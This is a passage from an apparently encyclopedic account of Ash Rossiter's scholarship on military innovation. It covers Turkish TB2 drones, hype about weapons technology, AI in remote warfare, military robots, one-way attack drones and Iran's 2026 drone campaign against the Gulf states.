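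The war in Ukraine raised a more serious doubt about the TB2. Ukraine had ordered the drones in 2019, and many people expected them to help defeat the Russian army in 2022. Spyridon Plakoudas, whom Rossiter later joined at Rabdan Academy, and Sofitis found that the TB2 was less successful than expected. They cite estimates that Russia had up to ten electronic-warfare complexes for every 20 kilometres of front, and that a fixed-wing drone survived about six flights on average. Baykar still had its best year of sales, and Albania became the TB2's 27th operator in December 2022.

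These findings suggest that the earlier victories depended partly on weak opponents, which Rossiter and Cannon's emphasis on Turkish learning can obscure. But Rossiter had warned in December 2021 that other states were studying Turkey's methods and that its drones might meet better-equipped enemies next time. The TB2's sales are still understandable, because Baykar could advertise a cheap drone as "combat-tested", and a government fighting insurgents does not need one that can survive Russian air defences. As Rossiter had expected, the TB2 was still driving Turkey's leading position in the world market in January 2026, according to *Turkey's Drone Industry* (Sainz, 2026).

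### Hype and artificial intelligence

*Hyping emerging military technology* (2023) turns the doubts in Rossiter's work on lasers and ground robots into a general argument. It defines hype as excessive expectations about the near-term impact of an emerging technology. Historians and international relations scholars had often noticed hype, Rossiter writes, but had made little attempt to explain why it happens or how it affects military innovation. He offers a framework for studying how hype influences the officials who choose a state's weapons. Because war is always possible, ignoring a promising technology can seem more dangerous to them than wasting money on it.

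An expectation can be judged excessive only by comparison with what later happens, and officials in 1962 could not have known how long lasers would take. A theory of hype is therefore more useful for explaining old mistakes than for spotting new ones, unless scholars systematically check past predictions. They seldom do, according to *New precision strike weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian war*, even when the weapons finally reach a battlefield. *On optimism about new military technologies* supports Rossiter's general point by documenting a similar pattern of short-term American over-optimism, which it traces to psychological, cultural and institutional causes.

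He was less definite about drones. In *Military technology and revolutions in warfare* (2023), his three-page introduction to a journal debate, he asked whether they deserve their reputation as a revolutionary weapon and left readers to decide.

Rossiter took a firmer position on AI. *International Politics* published *AI-enabled remote warfare* (Rossiter, 2021) online in July 2021, seven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in print in 2023. He uses "remote warfare" to mean the Western preference for killing from a distance with precision weapons, at little risk to Western soldiers. He argues that the West's advantage was shrinking because rivals had acquired some precision weapons and developed countermeasures. Military experts and technology enthusiasts in the West hoped that AI would restore it.

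Rossiter does not think AI will restore this advantage soon. He says its supporters overstate its near-term effect, play down long-standing technical problems and overlook the new weaknesses that relying on it creates. In the longer term he expects change, but it may hurt the West. AI may favour large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or lead to the widespread use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. *Changing Participation in War* adds that autonomy would let a state field far more machines than it has soldiers to operate them. Humans would still direct the war and be responsible for it, though he thinks that to survive, armies might have to let machines make some decisions about killing.

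Kirichenko (2025) reports that drones cause 70–80% of battlefield casualties in Ukraine. AI has raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, from 30–50% to around 80%. This large effect, within about four years of Rossiter's article, counts against his doubts about the near term. It also blurs his contrast between mass and precision, since cheap drones now offer both. But Russia is developing the same targeting systems as Ukraine, which supports his view that AI would not restore the West's old advantage.

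## Rabdan Academy and the work on cheap attack drones since 2024

By mid-2025 Rossiter had left Khalifa University for Rabdan Academy, a government institution in Abu Dhabi that teaches security, defence and crisis management. He does research and teaches there, and the academy lists eight teaching areas for him, including military innovation, intelligence and the conduct of contemporary warfare.

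His biographies don't give the date of his move from Khalifa to Rabdan. Khalifa was still announcing his books in January 2021, and the Rabdan profile appears to predate July 2025, because it lists his article on Central Asia as forthcoming. Some older profiles give the Khalifa post. Air University's review of his 2024 book, *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, does too, so he may still have been at Khalifa when the book went to press.

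Outside the academy, he is also a fellow of the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which brings together scholars, practitioners and policymakers who deal with insurgents, proxies and other irregular forces. He co-edits Exeter Strategic and Security Studies, a book series from University of Exeter Press, according to the initiative's *Ash Rossiter*.

### *Warfare in the Robotics Age*

In 2020 Rossiter doubted that ground robots would soon transform land warfare. He and Peter Layton, a visiting fellow at Griffith University in Australia, then examined the same question for robots on land, at sea and in the air. In *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, Rossiter and Layton (2024) define a robot as a machine with sensors, a computer and "effectors", the parts that let it move and act on its surroundings.

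After a chapter on the history of military robots, the book turns to the technologies behind them. Lieutenant Colonel Tyler J. Hughes of the US Air Force, who reviewed it for Air University, highlights AI, autonomous systems and advanced computing. Rossiter and Layton think AI that learns as it goes could change war most in the long run but is the hardest to use because it is unpredictable. They consider autonomous vehicles working alongside soldiers much more likely in the near future.

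Rossiter and Layton think only a handful of states can produce real breakthroughs in these machines, because few can keep paying for long and risky research. They treat South Korea, a middle power that has invested heavily in robotics, as a partial exception. But private companies now do much of the relevant research, so armed forces increasingly adapt commercial products. Latecomers can also copy a proven design without paying for the failures that came before it. American troops, for example, once boasted that night-vision goggles let them "own the night", but their enemies soon had the goggles too.

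Cost and reorganisation limit how fast a weapon spreads, as in Rossiter's 2018 article on militants' drones, but presentation also matters, because officers accept a new machine more readily if it seems to improve what they already do. The Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet took this approach in 1921, when he called for an auxiliary air arm to support the army and navy. Six years later he admitted that he had toned down his real views to avoid offending his superiors. Rossiter and Layton expect most armed forces to take longer to adopt robots than many analysts think, unless a serious defeat forces faster change, as Prussia's collapse did in 1806.

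The last chapters cover how robots might change fighting and relations between states. One old theory holds that weapons combining mobility with firepower favour the attacker and so make war more likely. Many military robots have both, but Rossiter and Layton decline to call robots offensive in general because they can do many different jobs. They also argue that packs of uncrewed vessels that hunt submarines could, in theory, weaken nuclear deterrence by threatening the forces a nuclear power relies on to retaliate.

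They stop short of predicting a revolution, describing robots' revolutionary potential as "largely confined to potential at present" and any line between revolutionary and ordinary change as arbitrary. They also repeat Rossiter's earlier warnings about hype.

Hughes calls the book well balanced and highly informative. He notes that it contains no concrete forecast of how or when robots will change war, but he finds two general predictions in it for the near to medium term. The first is that robots will replace some of the people in combat, and the second is that they will probably be small, fairly dispensable machines that operate in swarms. The second is more useful because it specifies the kind of robot to expect, so events can contradict it.

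One weakness of the book is its focus on governments. Rossiter and Layton call states' armed forces "by far the most consequential users" of military robots. That judgment is reasonable for machines that only a few countries can develop, but less so for a drone that a militia can assemble from smuggled and locally made parts.

### The argument for one-way attack drones

Rossiter next studied this kind of drone with Marcel Plichta, a doctoral candidate at the University of St Andrews and former analyst at the US Department of Defense. In *A One-way Attack Drone Revolution?*, published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Plichta and Rossiter (2024) argue that scholars have concentrated on the wrong drones. Most research on drones and war is about sophisticated military models, which are so expensive that no state has many. Plichta and Rossiter instead study one-way attack drones, which are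 cheap uncrewed aircraft that destroy themselves on their targets.

They conclude from recent and ongoing conflicts that these drones already bring tactical gains. They also argue that using the drones against an enemy's homeland can have strategic effects, but only under certain circumstances.

Plichta's *Beyond Reapers and DJI Mavics*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative a year earlier, had noted that scholars of irregular warfare mostly studied either large armed drones such as the American Reaper or small commercial quadcopters. The Iranian Shahed-136 fits neither group. It probably costs about $30,000, and estimates of its range go up to 2,000 kilometres, far beyond any quadcopter. Defenders who had prepared for small numbers of very capable aircraft and missiles now faced large numbers of mediocre ones.

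His examples came from Yemen, Ukraine and Syria. In January 2023 three drones attacked an American-led coalition base in southern Syria. The defenders shot down two, and the third injured two Syrian fighters. In March another drone killed an American contractor and injured six other Americans at a different base.

In Wavell Room's *Ukraine's One Way Attack Drones* (2024), Plichta explains why slow drones that cannot manoeuvre still strain a country's defences, even though they should be easy to shoot down and often are. A drone that can fly hundreds of miles threatens everything within that distance, so the defender has to spread its protection thinly. The defender may also run out of interceptors, especially if missiles arrive along with the drones. The cheaper defences tend to have a short range. Britain's DragonFire laser reportedly costs about £10 a shot, but the only public figure for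 its range was about two miles. Rossiter was hopeful in 2018 about lasers as a defence against cheap drones, but short range is an important limitation.

Cheap drones should therefore do the most harm to a country that has valuable targets spread over a wide area and too few affordable ways to protect them, provided the attacker has enough drones to keep attacking.

### Ukraine, Yemen and the sceptics

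Russia meets much of that description. Its refineries, airbases and factories are spread across an enormous territory. Ukraine's first known one-way drone strike on one of these sites was against an oil refinery in Rostov in June 2022. In *Precise mass in action*, Plichta (2025) studied the campaign from that month until January 2025 and found that the drones did Russia severe harm even though its air defences could shoot them down. According to Wavell Room, Russia had to move air-defence systems away from other tasks and hang nets around some of its facilities.

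The study supports the 2024 article, but it comes from one of the article's two authors, so it is not an independent test. It also measures costs, and Russia kept fighting throughout the period. Severe costs count as a strategic effect only if that term does not require the enemy to change its policy.

Sceptics of a drone revolution usually apply the higher standard of whether drones can decide a war. Rogers and Hutto (2025), in *The drone revolution?*, trace much of this scepticism to the political scientist Stephen Biddle. In his view, armies succeed by combining their weapons well and using cover and dispersal, and new technology only adds to what such an army can do. Antonio Calcara and his co-authors object more specifically that drones cannot overcome air defences and so give the attacker no great advantage.

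Rogers and Hutto think both sides are right about different wars. They argue that no single weapon will decide the war in Ukraine, because two industrial states are fighting over territory and national survival with every weapon they have. They reach the opposite conclusion about Yemen, where Saudi Arabia intervened against the Houthis in 2015. By 2022 the Houthis had carried out more than 350 drone strikes, many on targets deep inside Saudi Arabia. Rogers and Hutto argue that these attacks pushed the Saudis into a truce and then into repairing relations with Iran, the Houthis' main supplier.

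This is the best evidence for Plichta and Rossiter's stronger claim, and it suggests a political condition to add to the military ones, since Saudi Arabia had chosen to enter the war and could leave without risking its survival. But the Houthis also made about 1,000 rocket and missile attacks over the same years, nearly three times the number of drone strikes, so the outcome cannot be attributed to drones alone. ACLED's *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* (2024) also links Houthi attacks to the ceasefire of April 2022, but describes what drones achieve as "symbolic victories" that depend on continuous innovation.

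Rossiter is among the sceptics on one of Rogers and Hutto's cases. In late 2021 rebels from the Tigray region were advancing on the Ethiopian capital when the government began using armed drones from the UAE, Turkey and Iran. Rogers and Hutto believe the drones saved the government. They say there is little evidence for Rossiter and Cannon's argument that ordinary attack aircraft accounted for much of Ethiopia's air power in the war, though they admit that reliable information about the strikes is scarce. The dispute is about large, reusable drones, so it doesn't directly affect the 2024 article, but it does show that Rossiter's case for cheap drones did not come from a general enthusiasm for drones.

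### Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026

The largest test so far took place in the region where Rossiter works. The United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its Supreme Leader (Johnson 2026, *Expert Comment*). Iran retaliated against the Arab Gulf states as well as Israel. Analysts quoted in Kyiv Post's *Gulf Defenses Unprepared for Iranian Drones, Analysts Say* thought Iran was trying to make Washington end the war.

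In CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, Kateryna Bondar used official reports and open sources to count the attacks of 1–8 March. Drones, mainly one-way models of the Shahed family, made up about 71% of the recorded strikes. The UAE was the main target, with 1,422 drones and 246 missiles. Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on the first day, then between 190 and 392 strikes a day.

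Iran chose its weapons according to the target. Drones accounted for about 85% of the strikes on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where Iran wanted to disrupt the economy and exhaust the defences. In Qatar, which hosts the American air base at Al Udeid, about 68% of strikes used missiles. Bondar suggests that Iran preferred missiles where it needed speed or a more certain hit. Iran thus used cheap drones to supplement better weapons rather than replace them.

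Gulf air defences performed well against missiles. The UAE's defence ministry reported on 1 March that it had detected 165 ballistic missiles and destroyed 152, or 92%, while the other 13 fell into the sea. Butterworth-Hayes quotes these figures in *Iran's Shahed retaliatory drone attacks raise new C-UAS questions for defence planners*, along with a count of 541 drones detected. The missile rate is a poor guide to how well the country could stop drones, which fly low and slowly and came in much larger numbers. Bondar's totals for the UAE also count drones detected, so they measure the burden on the defences better than the damage.

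Enough weapons got through to do serious damage. They hit targets including Kuwait's Mina Al-Ahmadi refinery, Emirati desalination plants and Dubai's international airport, according to BISI's *The Shahed model*. On 11 March a drone set fire to oil storage tanks at the Omani port of Salalah, as a satellite image in Al-Mohanadi (2026), *Gulf states can contain the threat from Iran and Israel*, shows. In the crowded sky, Kuwaiti air defences also shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

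A smaller attack shows why a high interception rate can be misleading. On 4 May, nearly a month after the main fighting stopped, Iran fired on the UAE again. Fawzy (2026), in *Assessing the Implications of Iran's Latest Attacks on the UAE*, cites reports that the defenders intercepted 15 missiles and four drones. One drone still crashed and started a fire in the oil zone at Fujairah, a port that lets the UAE export oil without using the Strait of Hormuz. Three people were injured.

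This bears out the more modest half of Plichta and Rossiter's argument. It also makes the objection about air defences look too narrow, since a defender can shoot down most of the drones and still suffer. The case for strategic effects is less clear. Brent crude rose about 38% to around $109 a barrel, but Iran was also threatening shipping in the strait, which would have raised prices even without the drones. Ceasefire talks followed, but it is hard to tell how much the attacks on the Gulf contributed to them. Iran also could not, or did not, keep up its early pace. Nearly 3,000 missiles and drones targeted the UAE over six months, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026), and by Bondar's count more than half of them came in the first eight days of March.

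The drones' cost advantage may not last either. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, as much as 130 Shaheds at the price Plichta gives. But Ukraine now uses small interceptor drones that cost $2,000 to $4,000 each, and its officials say they succeed more than 60% of the time. At that rate, destroying a Shahed would take less than $7,000 worth of interceptors on average, even at the higher price. The defender must also pay for sensors and trained crews over a wide area. Still, Ukraine's president signed ten-year defence agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in March 2026 to export these systems.

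Cheap attack drones have spread to the strongest armed forces. WiredGov's *Clear Warning* (2026), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, describes the conflict as the first major war between states in which both sides used these drones from the start. Rossiter does not appear to have commented publicly on the war or published anything about it.

### Undersea cables and Abu Dhabi's arms industry

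Before the war, Rossiter had written about uncrewed vehicles and undersea cables in *Cable Risk and Resilience in the Age of Uncrewed Undersea Vehicles*, published in the journal *Marine Policy* in January 2025. Undersea cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents and are too long for any navy to guard completely, a problem similar to the one Plichta describes on land. Resilience matters because a network that can reroute traffic and repair breaks quickly depends less on stopping every attack.

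He had also written about command and control in *The Air Power Journal* in December 2024. That article is about how extended reality, which includes technologies such as virtual-reality headsets, might be used to manage a battle.

In March 2025, Rossiter published two articles on arms industries, which he had earlier studied in India and Turkey. With Caglar Kurc and Martin Novella, he wrote an introduction to the defence-industry policies of small and medium powers for the journal *Defence Studies*. With Athol Yates, his co-author on Gulf history, he wrote *Abu Dhabi's Drive for Defence Industrialization* for the same journal. As the subtitle indicates, they regard economic diversification as the most important aim. Abu Dhabi depends largely on oil, and an arms industry offers it skilled work and another source of income.

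EDGE, the arms group that Abu Dhabi owns, fits this explanation fairly well. Abu Dhabi formed it in 2019 by combining existing Emirati defence companies. Al-Monitor reports that it now employs 19,000 people and earns most of its revenue from exports. A government concerned only with arming its own forces would have less reason to build a company that sells mainly to foreigners. As in India's case, though, exports do not prove that a country is self-reliant.

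The 2026 war strengthened the security motive, because the UAE had to defend itself against more Iranian drones than any of its neighbours. The war also helped sales. Khaled Al Zaabi, a senior EDGE executive, said the company had only "a handful" of battle-proven products before the war and many afterwards, and that demand had grown by "magnitudes", though he gave no figures.
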